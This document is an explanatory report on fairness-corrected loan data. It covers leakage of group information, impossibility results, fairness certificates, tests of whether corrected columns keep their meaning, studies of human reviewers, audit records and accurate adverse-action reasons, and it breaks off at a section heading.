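Converting every income from dollars to euros is a simple invertible map that changes the numbers but keeps all their information about sex. *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* (2022) acknowledges that flows also keep this kind of information because they are invertible, but notes that an invertible map can still make the groups harder to tell apart in practice.

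Cerrato and colleagues extended the argument to ordinary neural networks in 2024. Functions such as tanh never turn two different numbers into the same number, so a network built from them may give every customer a different code and lose nothing. The proof treats every layer as one-to-one and assumes unlimited numerical precision. A layer that compresses ten columns into three cannot be one-to-one for all possible files, although in a real dataset it will usually give different customers different codes. Randomness and coarse rounding avoid the problem, which fits the results of the recovery test. ReLU, a common function that turns every negative number into zero, also avoids it, but an adversarial classifier with ReLU still did not remove the information consistently. The flow that leaked in the same tests was the one that sets a dimension to zero to break invertibility.

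To remove information about sex, T has to merge files that were different. Quantile repair does this by giving the same corrected income to people in different groups, so only someone who knows a customer's group can reverse it. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) develops this idea with a separate invertible network for each group, trained so that both groups' outputs have nearly the same distribution. It also gives a limit on any attacker:

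highest accuracy ≤ (1 + distance between the groups' distributions) / 2

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. At a distance of 0.1, no attacker can guess a person's group correctly more than 55% of the time when the groups are equally large. But the method, like quantile repair, needs every new applicant's group.

A lender that applies one rule to every file can solve this more simply by storing the raw files separately for the auditor and the credit officer. It must guard the list of corrections as carefully as the raw files, because subtracting a correction from the corrected value gives the original.

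### No guarantee for every pool of applicants

The result of a recovery test applies only to the people the bank tested. Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every possible pool of applicants. If a rule approves some people and declines others, there must be approved people in one group and declined people in the other. In a pool made up of only those people, the two groups' approval rates differ by 100 percentage points.

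Less extreme changes in the mix of customers can also make approval rates unequal. In the first quantile repair example, the bank uses a cut-off of $3,500 on corrected income and approves three of the five customers in each group. Suppose it opens a branch that attracts the three highest earners in group A and the four lowest earners in group B. Using the same cut-off there, it approves all three from A but only two of the four from B.

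Lechner and colleagues point out that loan applicants differ by lender, branch, loan size and date. One of their examples is a branch where the ratio of one group to the other differs from the training data. That change alone would not break demographic parity, which compares rates within each group. The problem arises when the kinds of people who apply from each group change.

Their main theorem covers equalised odds, which requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. It concerns two different prediction tasks on the same population, where the groups' success rates differ in at least one task. No representation can do all of the following:

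- guarantee equalised odds for every possible predictor in one task,
- guarantee the same in the other task, and
- allow perfect predictions in both.

Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a car loan, and that 45 of those men and 20 of those women would also repay a mortgage. If the representation allows perfect predictions in both tasks, a lender can use the perfect mortgage predictor to decide on car loans. The lender would then approve 75% of the men who would repay a car loan but only 50% of the women who would.

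If 30 women would repay a mortgage instead of 20, both figures would be 75%. But a lender could then use the perfect car loan predictor to decide on mortgages, and it would wrongly approve 15 of 55 men (27%) and 10 of 70 women (14%). Lechner and colleagues show that two different tasks can pass in both directions only if men and women have equal success rates in each. (The proof overlooks one harmless exception, which is a pair of exact opposites such as predicting repayment and predicting default.)

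Despite these results, a representation can guarantee demographic parity for every predictor and every task when the developer knows the population, because parity does not depend on the outcomes. A developer who also has the outcomes for one task can aim for equalised odds in that task. The theorems concern guarantees that must hold even when users want to discriminate, so they don't imply that a lender who wants accurate scores will produce a large gap. They also don't show how much fairness is possible if predictions for both tasks can be somewhat less than perfect. A bank should repeat the recovery test whenever it enters a new market or its applicants change.

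### Effective or harmless, but not both

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, split the field's original aim into two properties:

- A fair representation is effective if it removes information about the group that an ordinary model would have used.
- It is harmless if it keeps all the information in the raw data that helps to predict the outcome for new people.

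They prove that a fair representation cannot both have an effect and preserve accuracy when the new people come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the signs of sex in a loan file help to predict repayment, even after accounting for everything else in the file. An ordinary model will use them, so removing them has an effect but reduces accuracy. If they don't help, an ordinary model won't use them, so a fair representation has nothing to remove.

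The argument assumes that an ordinary model learns to use exactly the information that matters. With little data, a model may pick up signs of sex by accident, and a fair representation might then improve its predictions by preventing this. Jones and colleagues doubt this is common with large models and datasets, but it could matter to a small lender.

"Harmless" here refers only to accuracy. Despite the theorem, a bank can reasonably decide that a smaller gap in approvals is worth some lost accuracy. But the theorem is a reason to doubt a vendor who promises to remove all useful signs of sex without losing accuracy.

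A fair representation can still improve accuracy if the training data contain a bias that will be absent later. Jones and colleagues tested this with medical images, using 11 combinations of a dataset and a protected characteristic and 660 training runs. When training and test data matched, the fair representations were about as accurate as ordinary models or worse. The researchers then damaged the training data for one group in three ways, and tested on undamaged data:

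| Change to half of the group's disease cases | Effect of the fair representation |
|---|---|
| Blurred the image | Helped that group where its members were easy to identify |
| Deleted the case | Little or no benefit |
| Labelled the case as healthy | Little or no benefit |

The results depended heavily on how easily a model could identify the group from the raw images. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports AUCs for predicting sex that range from 0.642 with photographs of the retina to 0.986 with chest X-rays. Where the AUC was low, the fair representations made predictions substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because removing faint signs of the group also removed signs of disease.

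The recovery test is worth running on the raw data before building a transformation. If attackers can barely identify the group, a transformation has little to remove and may do more harm than good. The evidence for this harm comes from images with artificial damage, so it may not carry over to loan files. Better evidence is hard to get because it requires a test set without the bias, and a bank that had such data could train on them directly.

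### Certificates for later uses

An ordinary recovery test gives an estimate for the people tested. A certificate provides a stronger guarantee: an upper bound, at a stated confidence level, on the gap in decisions that any later user could cause. It is most useful when the producer doesn't know how the data will be used, since Pouget and colleagues found that checking a single task overestimates fairness.

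Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the producer choose both numbers. The producer sets a maximum gap in demographic parity, ε, and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The method, FRG, then aims to guarantee that

P(largest gap any predictor can cause ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

FRG works in four steps:

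1. It holds back part of the data, which was 10% of the training set in the experiments.
2. It uses the rest to train a representation that it expects to pass the test.
3. It trains a separate attacker on the same data to predict the protected characteristic.
4. It runs the attacker on the held-back people and calculates an upper confidence limit for the gap. If the limit is no higher than ε, it releases the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

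Suppose ε is 8 points, δ is 10%, and the bank has held back 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The attacker labels 52% of the women and 49% of the men as women, a gap of 3 points. Allowing for chance, the upper limit on the gap is about 6.7 points, so the representation passes. If ε were 4 points, it would fail even with ten times as many people, because the limit would only fall to about 4.2 points. The bank may not keep adjusting the representation and retesting it on the same people, because one version would eventually pass by luck.

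Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six earlier methods on three datasets, training each method 20 times and setting δ at 10%. FRG stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs and returned a solution in at least 90%. Four of the earlier methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on new people. FARE, an older certificate method, also stayed within the limits, but it could often certify only gaps several times larger than those requested. FRG's predictions tended to be more accurate than those of the other methods that reliably met the limits.

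Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%, since a method that never failed in 20 runs could still have a true rate of about 14%. Some of the limits were also loose. On Californian income data, with marital status as the protected characteristic, they ranged from 16 to 48 points. A lender with a valid certificate for a gap of that size could still have a serious fairness problem.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the held-back people and all future people come from the same population, the sample is large enough for the statistical test, and the attacker is the best possible one. Luo and colleagues can only approximate the best possible attacker with a trained model, so the real gap could exceed the certified one if a later user builds a better attacker. They considered mathematical limits that don't depend on an attacker, but found them too loose to be useful.

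FRG's representation is a hidden code that takes each person's protected characteristic as an input, so it would not suit the bank in the car loan example. But the proof does not depend on how the producer made the representation, so the bank could apply the same test to columns it had corrected with a rule that doesn't need each applicant's sex. The certificate would then cover new uses of the data, such as setting credit limits, as long as the applicants came from the same population. It would not cover a new branch whose customers differ from those in the test, for the reason Lechner and colleagues proved.

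## Testing whether corrected columns keep their meaning for reviewers and auditors

A corrected column can pass every recovery test and still mislead its readers. A column has preserved semantics if someone who knows the original can read the corrected version correctly. This requires the file to keep its original columns, but that is not enough, because a transformation can put almost any number under the heading "income".

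### Two corrections that a fairness measure cannot tell apart

In the quantile repair example, five customers in group A earned $2,000 to $6,000 a month and five in group B earned $1,000 to $5,000. Suppose the bank leaves group A alone and changes group B's incomes to match group A's. It can keep group B's order, so that the lowest earner in B gets the lowest income in A, or reverse it, so that the lowest earner gets the highest.

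| Raw income, group B | Corrected in order | Correction | Corrected in reverse | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | +$1,000 | $6,000 | +$5,000 |
| $2,000 | $3,000 | +$1,000 | $5,000 | +$3,000 |
| $3,000 | $4,000 | +$1,000 | $4,000 | +$1,000 |
| $4,000 | $5,000 | +$1,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |
| $5,000 | $6,000 | +$1,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |

Either way, group B ends up with the same five incomes as group A, so demographic parity and the recovery test give the same results for both corrections. The average correction is also the same, at $1,000, but the reversed version makes the poorest customer the richest.

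A measure that uses repayment records may reveal the difference. Suppose only the three highest earners in each group would repay, and the bank approves applicants whose corrected income is at least $4,000. With the in-order correction, it approves all six who would repay. With the reversed correction, it approves the three lowest earners in group B, only one of whom would repay, so B's true positive rate falls to 33%.

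If the bank reverses both groups, this clue disappears too. Each corrected income is then $8,000 minus its in-order value, and a model trained on the column learns that a low "income" predicts repayment. The model can make the same decisions as before, with the same accuracy and fairness. A validator would notice a scorecard that deducts points for higher income, but could easily miss the same pattern in a complex model.

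### What narrows the choice

The most common way to rule out absurd corrections is to prefer the smallest change. Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change, makes this precise. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) looks for a minimal repair that moves both groups to a shared distribution close to their original ones.

The result depends on how the bank measures cost. The table compares three ways of giving group B the same incomes as group A.

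| Correction to group B | Total change | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Add $1,000 to every income | $5,000 | 5 million |
| Raise only the lowest income, from $1,000 to $6,000 | $5,000 | 25 million |
| Reverse the order | $13,000 | 45 million |

If the bank only adds up the dollar changes, it has no reason to prefer a small increase for everyone to an enormous one for the poorest customer. Squaring each change before adding penalises large corrections more heavily, so the bank would choose the small increases. With a single column, the correction with the smallest total squared change always keeps people in the same order.

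With several columns, customers have no single obvious order, since one may have a higher income and another a longer credit history. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) instead uses a condition called cyclical monotonicity, which means that exchanging corrected files among any number of customers cannot reduce the total squared change. The bank must still decide how many dollars of income count as much as one year of credit history, and a different weighting can produce different corrections.

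A small correction isn't necessarily a true one. Three different stories fit the incomes in the example:

- Every file in group B omits $1,000 a month, perhaps from second jobs that the bank never asks about. Adding $1,000 to each income makes the column more accurate.
- Four files are right, and the fifth belongs to someone who earns $6,000 but declared $1,000. Only that file needs correcting.
- All five files are right, and employers pay group B less. Adding $1,000 then shows what these customers might have earned with equal pay, not what they earn.

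The bank can't choose between these stories from the ten incomes alone; it needs other evidence, such as payslips. Jones and Glocker argue more generally that opposing causal models can fit the same data, so every method of correcting bias has to assume one. It must also assume which influences of group membership are acceptable. They write about medical images, but the argument applies equally to loan files.

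Some of these assumptions are easy to overlook. The method in *Optimal Transport for Fairness* removes differences between groups only among people who share another chosen attribute. If a bank chose occupation, it would leave pay gaps between occupations in the data and so treat those gaps as legitimate.

### Seven conditions for preserved semantics

A bank can check the following conditions with its own data. If any of them fails, the bank has reason to doubt that reviewers can read the column correctly.

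1. **The original column could hold every corrected value.** Before training, write down each column's permitted range and whether it takes only whole numbers. Then count the corrected values that break these rules. Signs of failure include a negative income or 2.3 prior offences. One of the flows that Cerrato and colleagues trained raised the average law school admission test score of the lower-scoring ethnic group from 28.9 to 50.6, although the highest possible score at the time was 48.

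2. **The columns make sense together.** Check rules that link columns, such as that nobody aged 22 has a nine-year credit history. Then train a classifier to distinguish corrected files from raw ones, and read the files it identifies most confidently. Some difference is normal, because the correction has moved the groups, but an impossible file is a failure. The employment variation rate in the bank marketing data is a quarterly economic statistic, so all customers contacted in the same quarter should have the same figure. A network that corrects it separately for each customer would give them different ones.

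3. **People in the same group stay in order.** Take every pair of people in a group and count how often the correction swaps them. Reversing group B swaps all ten pairs, and raising only the lowest income to $6,000 swaps four. For a network that uses several columns, also raise one applicant's income in steps of $100 with everything else fixed. Her corrected income should never fall. Randomness can break this condition. The random repair in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) gives some people their repaired values and leaves others with their raw ones. If a repair adds $500, a customer who earns $3,000 could move to $3,500 while another in the same group stays at $3,200.

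4. **The column has a stated meaning that holds across groups.** Decide whether a corrected income of $3,500 is an amount of money or a rank within a group, and write a definition in one or two sentences. Then give reviewers the definition and some raw files, and ask them to work out the corrected values. The column fails if they can't do so, or if they need to know a customer's sex but aren't allowed to see it.

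5. **Corrections have the expected sign and size.** Before training, record which way each group's values should move and the largest acceptable change for one person. Afterwards, examine individual corrections as well as averages, because the in-order and reversed corrections have the same average. In the law school data, an adversarial ranker lowered the higher group's average score from 37.7 to 33.1 and raised the lower group's from 28.9 to 30.9. These averages moved as expected, but someone would still have to check individual students.

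6. **Retraining produces similar corrections.** Train the transformation several times, with different random starting points and different samples of customers, and compare each person's corrections. It is a failure if the applicant's income rises by $250 in one run and falls by $100 in the next. Small groups need special attention. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, warn that repairs for under-represented groups are poorly learnt. If incomes have a standard deviation of $1,000, an average based on 1,000 people is usually accurate to within about $60, but one based on ten people may be wrong by $600.

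7. **Small changes contain no hidden information.** Suppose every man's corrected income ends in an even number of dollars and every woman's in an odd number. Reviewers would see ordinary incomes, but a flexible model could work out everyone's sex. To test for this, round the columns to the precision that reviewers use, perhaps $50, and repeat the recovery test. A large drop in leakage means that the small digits were revealing group membership. A training penalty may not prevent this. With the Gaussian similarity that Quadrianto and colleagues use in HSIC, $3,500 and $3,501 can count as almost identical, so the penalty would barely change.

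The next table applies these conditions to quantile repair and to the data translation network of Quadrianto and colleagues.

| Condition | Quantile repair | Data translation |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | Met for amounts, but counts can become fractions | Not guaranteed, since training sets no limits for individual columns |
| Plausible combinations | Not guaranteed, since it repairs each column separately | Weakly encouraged by the reconstruction loss; no published test |
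| Order within groups | Met | Not guaranteed; no published test |
| Stated meaning | Rank within a group, expressed in dollars | No short definition |
| Expected sign and size | Known in advance from the sorted lists | Known only after training; "wife" fell as expected, but hundreds of men gained makeup |
| Similar corrections after retraining | Identical on the same data, but unreliable for small groups | "Wife" fell in all ten repeats; no published comparison for individuals |
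| No hidden information | Met within each column, but combinations can reveal the group | No published test |

Quantile repair can preserve a column's meaning for readers who know the column shows a rank, though "monthly income" would then be the wrong heading. There is much less evidence for data translation, so a bank that wants to use it would have to run most of these tests itself.

The bank can easily fix some failures by rounding the values or writing a better label. It should be more careful about forcing impossible values back into range, because a network that gives one customer a negative income may also have given others incomes that are wrong but look normal. If the correction reverses the order or has an unexpected sign, the bank should reject it.

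### Whether people understand engineered columns

The seven tests measure properties of the data, not whether reviewers understand the columns. Experience with other kinds of engineered data suggests that familiar words aren't enough to ensure that they do.

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a year of work with child welfare screeners in the United States, who used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A simple linear model calculated the score from more than 400 columns, which people had designed by hand and labelled in ordinary English. When the researchers explained the scores, most of the confusion and distrust came from the columns, not from the model or the type of explanation. Screeners struggled with entries such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One expert could not see why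 two parents' missing dates of birth should lower a child's risk.

In another project, six satellite specialists asked for the software to mark values it had filled in where real readings were missing. Without these marks, users confused artificial values with real ones. A corrected income looks like one the bank measured, so reviewers probably need a similar mark.

Few researchers have measured this kind of understanding. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found only one that measured interpretability through a user study. In that study, 35 people received each column's definition and formula and then had to calculate its value for new data. The test of stated meaning above uses the same idea.

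### Whether explanations help people find errors

In a large experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 adults to judge five invented credit decisions. Participants imagined that they were the applicant and decided whether to accept or challenge each result. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed. The researchers paid participants for correct answers and randomly gave them one of four explanations:

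- a list of all the data available to the algorithm
- only the columns that mattered to the decision
- a combination of the two
- the combination plus the exact decision rule

The full list of data worked best on average. It helped people challenge flawed logic, for example when the algorithm ignored something relevant, but it made incorrect data harder to spot. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged its decisions less accurately. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information can hide an error, or can lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense.

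These participants were consumers, not professional reviewers, but the result is a warning about corrected data. To a credit officer, a corrected figure looks much like a wrong input, and in a list of 40 columns she may not notice that it differs from the raw file. Showing her only the columns that the transformation changed substantially, with the original values beside them, would probably be better.

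Accurate information can also make a bad model look good. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), 83 people reviewed predictions about who would pass the US bar exam. The model predicted that Black men would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive, but it is lower than the 94.8% the model would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass.

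All participants saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's predictions and a note about who had built the model. One group also saw accuracy statistics. Another saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's results, and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but it did not show what the model used to make its predictions.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Those who saw everything also trusted the model more than those who saw the least. Nobody fully identified what the model was using, and only three people came close. The extra information had no statistically significant effect on ratings of gender bias or overall bias, but people who saw the least rated the model as less fair on race.

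A bank could make the same mistake by showing a validator each customer's real income beside a score that the model had calculated from corrected income. Reviewers need to see the income value the model used.

### Whether explanations make decisions fairer

In the largest experiment with professionals, participants followed discriminatory and fair advice equally often. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. About a third had no AI support, another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and the rest had a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told those with AI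 support which kind they had and showed them the AI's grade for each of an applicant's characteristics.

Participants followed neither AI closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The AI still affected the results. Without AI, participants favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

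EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Reviewers who were shown how an AI graded each column were still not a reliable safeguard. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

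Another study found much better results when people saw an explanation of the AI's bias, but its evidence is weak. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole in invented cases based on COMPAS. Participants decided alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers generated the advice and charts artificially, so that neither would help predict who would reoffend.

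Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. The researchers also measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between cases with Black and white candidates, and this gap shrank. But participants made only 8 decisions on their own, compared with 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance alone tends to produce a larger gap when there are fewer decisions. The last column of the table shows the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

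| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap found | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| With advice and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Chance alone could therefore explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and concluded that the different numbers of decisions did not matter, but the calculation above suggests they did. The chart also lowered the system's usability score, from 73 out of 100 with AI advice alone to 65. About 60% of answers about which group the AI was treating unfairly were correct.

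In an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas, an AI predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could overrule it. De-Arteaga told ScienceBlog that explanations did not lead people to make better or fairer decisions.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given reviewers fairness-corrected columns and tested whether they read them correctly. Cerrato and colleagues and Quadrianto and colleagues interpreted their corrected data themselves. Gaudeul and colleagues came closest. They first tried a toolkit for reducing bias in data and models, but could not achieve satisfactory fairness for gender and nationality at the same time. They removed both columns instead, so participants never saw corrected values.

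A bank can run a basic version of the missing experiment before launch. It could adapt the design of *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), in which people reviewed loan applications with an AI's predictions. Some saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, a proxy for gender. The researchers also varied whether participants received explanations and whether they learned about possible bias.

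For corrected data, one group of reviewers could see only the corrected columns under their original names. Another could see the raw value, the corrected value and a short definition of the correction. Both would answer questions that have a right answer:

- How much does this customer earn?
- Which figure did the model use?
- If her income rose by $100, would the corrected figure rise too?
- Is this value a data error or an intended correction?

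The bank should include some files with deliberately absurd corrections, such as the reversed incomes. Reviewers who accept these are not really checking the column. If 60% of one group and 85% of the other would answer a question correctly, the bank needs about 50 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few banks have 100 validators, but a smaller test could still show that nearly everyone misreads a column.

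### What the audit file must hold

An auditor may arrive years after a decision, when the bank has retrained the transformation and its developers have left. Zytek and colleagues describe two properties that can help the auditor. A column is trackable if people can connect each value to the raw data behind it, and simulatable if they also know enough to recalculate it. A column corrected by regression can be both. A person can't recalculate a neural network's correction by hand, but an auditor can rerun the network if the bank has kept the exact version.

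The table shows what the bank should keep for the car loan, using invented details where the example had none.

| Item | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | Income $3,100; credit history 4 years | Compare them with payslips and credit records |
| Corrected values | Income $3,350; credit history 5.5 years | Confirm that the model scored these figures |
| Transformation and version | Version 3.2, with its code, settings and stored averages or network weights | Run it on the original file and check that it gives the same corrections |
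| Definition of each corrected column | "Income adjusted for scoring; not an estimate of earnings" | Check that letters and internal reports describe it correctly |
| Expected corrections | Women's incomes rise by at most $400, recorded before training | See whether the bank changed its expectations after seeing the results |
| Test results | The seven conditions, the recovery test and any test with reviewers, for version 3.2 | Check that the bank tested the version it used |
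| Access record | Who viewed data on customers' sex, when and why | Find out whether model developers or credit officers saw it |

The file should also include the decision and the scoring model's version. Without the version, the auditor could reproduce the corrected income but not the 58 points. If an outside company corrects the data and won't release its code, the bank's contract should require the company to keep old versions and rerun them on request.

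Access to group data needs separate rules. The compliance team needs it to check the order of customers within each group and to compare average corrections, and an auditor may need it to repeat those tests. Model developers can normally work with the corrected file and a summary of the test results. The credit officer needs the original and corrected values for the case she is reviewing, but seeing both will reveal the customer's sex if the correction depends directly on it.

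In the EU, a lender that uses ethnic data under Article 4a must eventually delete it. The lender should therefore save the test results as totals for each group, along with the code that produced them. An auditor could no longer repeat every test, but could still see what the lender had found.

US creditors must keep most consumer application records for 25 months under Regulation B. Since applicants generally have five years to sue, a bank that corrects its data would be wise to keep the transformation and its test results for at least that long.

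## Giving the affected person accurate reasons

The bank's audit file can hold all the original values, corrected values and versions of the transformation, but the letter to the applicant has room for about four short phrases. Those phrases can describe either the corrected values the model scored or the original values the applicant would recognise, and the choice can change which reason comes first.

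### Two levels of explanation

The bank can explain either the scoring model f alone, using the corrected values as inputs, or the whole chain, f(T(x)), using the original values.

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) built a simulated lending system from home-equity credit records. One model produced a fraud score, another produced a credit score, and a third, standing in for the bank, combined both scores with some data of its own. When they explained only the bank's model, the fraud and credit scores were the most important inputs, which would tell an applicant very little. When they explained all three models together, the important inputs included the age of the oldest account and the time since the last late payment.

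At either level, the reasons come from comparing the applicant with other applicants. The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. The bank can compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. In *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, Hall, Cox and colleagues (2021) consider good Shapley values generally consistent with both methods.

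*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, presents the Shapley method designed for these letters. The method uses the averaging described earlier for SHAP to divide the gap between the refused applicant and an approved reference applicant among the factors. In a scorecard that adds up points, the order in which the factors are changed doesn't matter, so each factor's Shapley value is the number of points by which the applicant falls below the reference on that factor.

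### One refusal with two different main reasons

Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points for each $1,000 of corrected monthly income, plus points for low credit card use. The reference applicant has a corrected income of $3,500 and scores 60, the pass mark. An applicant in group A earns $3,000, which the bank's group correction lowers to $2,500. She gets 10 fewer points than the reference applicant for income and 8 fewer for card use, so she scores 42.

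The scorecard gives no points for actual income, so to explain the whole chain, the bank has to work out what her $3,000 would have scored without the correction. It is $500 below the reference, which loses her 5 points. The other 5 points come from the correction.

| Source of the lost points | Explaining f, on corrected values | Explaining f(T(x)), on original values |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 5 |
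| Credit card use | 8 | 8 |
| Group correction | Not shown | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

The main reason is income in one column and card use in the other, although the applicant, the model and the score are the same.

The even split of the 10 income points also depends on the reference, a person whose income is $3,500 both before and after correction. No customer fits that description because the bank corrects everyone's income by $500. Customers with a corrected income of $3,500 earn $4,000 if they are in group A and $3,000 if they are in group B.

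| Reference applicant | Actual income | Points lost to income | Points lost to group correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $4,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Group B | $3,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Average of the two | $3,500 | 5 | 5 |

If the bank compares the applicant only with people in her own group, the correction disappears from the explanation. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model of mortality. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his risk seemed to depend heavily on his age and sex. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer seemed to matter and physical activity mattered much more. They recommend choosing comparison groups by characteristics that people can't change, such as age and sex. That makes sense in medicine, but a lender that did this would hide the part of the score that depended on the applicant's group.

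The choice of reference group affects the reasons given even when nobody has corrected the data. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with those narrow passers the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The main reason changed for 32% of applicants. One of them had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. Delinquency was the main reason in the first comparison, but credit use became the main reason in the second, because the similar passers had comparable delinquencies and used only 27% of their credit on average.

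Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because the letter should show where the application fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo method permits this, although its published example used a much stronger profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile of every column. For corrected data, the bank should also record the reference applicants' groups.

A transformation that applies one rule to every file has no separate entry for group membership, and its effect is spread across the original columns, including proxies for it. An explanation of the whole chain might therefore list "wife" or an occupation as a reason, even if the scorecard contains only income and card use. This would embarrass the bank, but it would help a validator by showing that the transformation relies on marital status, which US lenders generally may not hold against an applicant.

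### Three possible notices

The bank could send the applicant in group A any of these lists of reasons:

1. Income; credit card use.
2. Credit card use; income.
3. Credit card use; income; a reduction we made to your income because you belong to group A.

The first list, based on the corrected values, shows what the scorecard scored, but it doesn't show that half of the income shortfall came from the bank's own correction.

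The second list comes from the original values and leaves out the correction. It contains the same two phrases as the first list, and a US notice need not give amounts, so the applicant may not notice any difference. The difference matters more when more factors lowered the score than the letter can list. Suppose she also lost 9, 7 and 6 points on three other columns. Income would still come first with corrected values, but with original values it would come fifth and drop out of a four-reason letter.

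The third list conceals the least, but it still omits the size of the reduction and how the bank decided that she belonged to group A.

US law appears to favour the first list, because the reasons must accurately describe the factors scored. The bank should write "income as adjusted for our scoring", since plain "income" describes a different quantity. The second list is hard to defend because the scorecard never used her actual income. It also omits the correction, which took as many points off her score as her income did, and the CFPB commentary does not allow a creditor to leave out a principal reason.

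Even the first list is doubtful when the correction depends on each applicant's sex or race. The third is more accurate, but it would be written evidence of disparate treatment, and disclosing discrimination doesn't make it lawful. Shanklin and colleagues note that Congress wanted these notices partly because creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Giving "income" as the reason without disclosing the group correction would defeat that purpose.

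The first list, with the fuller label, works best for a transformation that ignores the applicant's own group. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a label. In the EU, the lender would also have to describe the correction if the applicant asked how it used her data.

### Enforcement over inaccurate reasons

US authorities have acted against lenders whose letters gave the wrong reasons, though not in a case involving corrected data. The closest example is the Massachusetts Attorney General's $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest, announced on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

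The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies. When employees declined an application, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models scored the applicant's degree type, the rank of her school and the average default rate of its former students, but some versions of the menu did not include all of these. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee who could not see how the scoring model worked had to work out why it had declined the applicant.

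A bank that adds a transformation to an existing system could easily repeat the first mistake, because its menu of reasons would already contain "income" but probably not "income as adjusted for our scoring".

The settlement requires Earnest to have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and to be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice. The settlement binds only Earnest, but it is a good standard for corrected data, because a transformation can work well on average and still produce a wrong reason for one person.

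The other case involved human reviewers. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) found that Citibank employees had treated card applicants as suspect if their surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan", which the employees associated with Armenian origin, and had then given other reasons for refusing them. One employee who had declined such an application asked a colleague to "gimme some reasons I can use". Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million in redress, mostly for the discrimination itself. The CFPB terminated the order in October 2025, according to its *Citibank, N.A* page.

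Citibank's employees deliberately hid the real reason. A bank with a sex-based correction could unintentionally produce a similar letter if its explanation software uses only the corrected columns.

### Telling the applicant what would change the result

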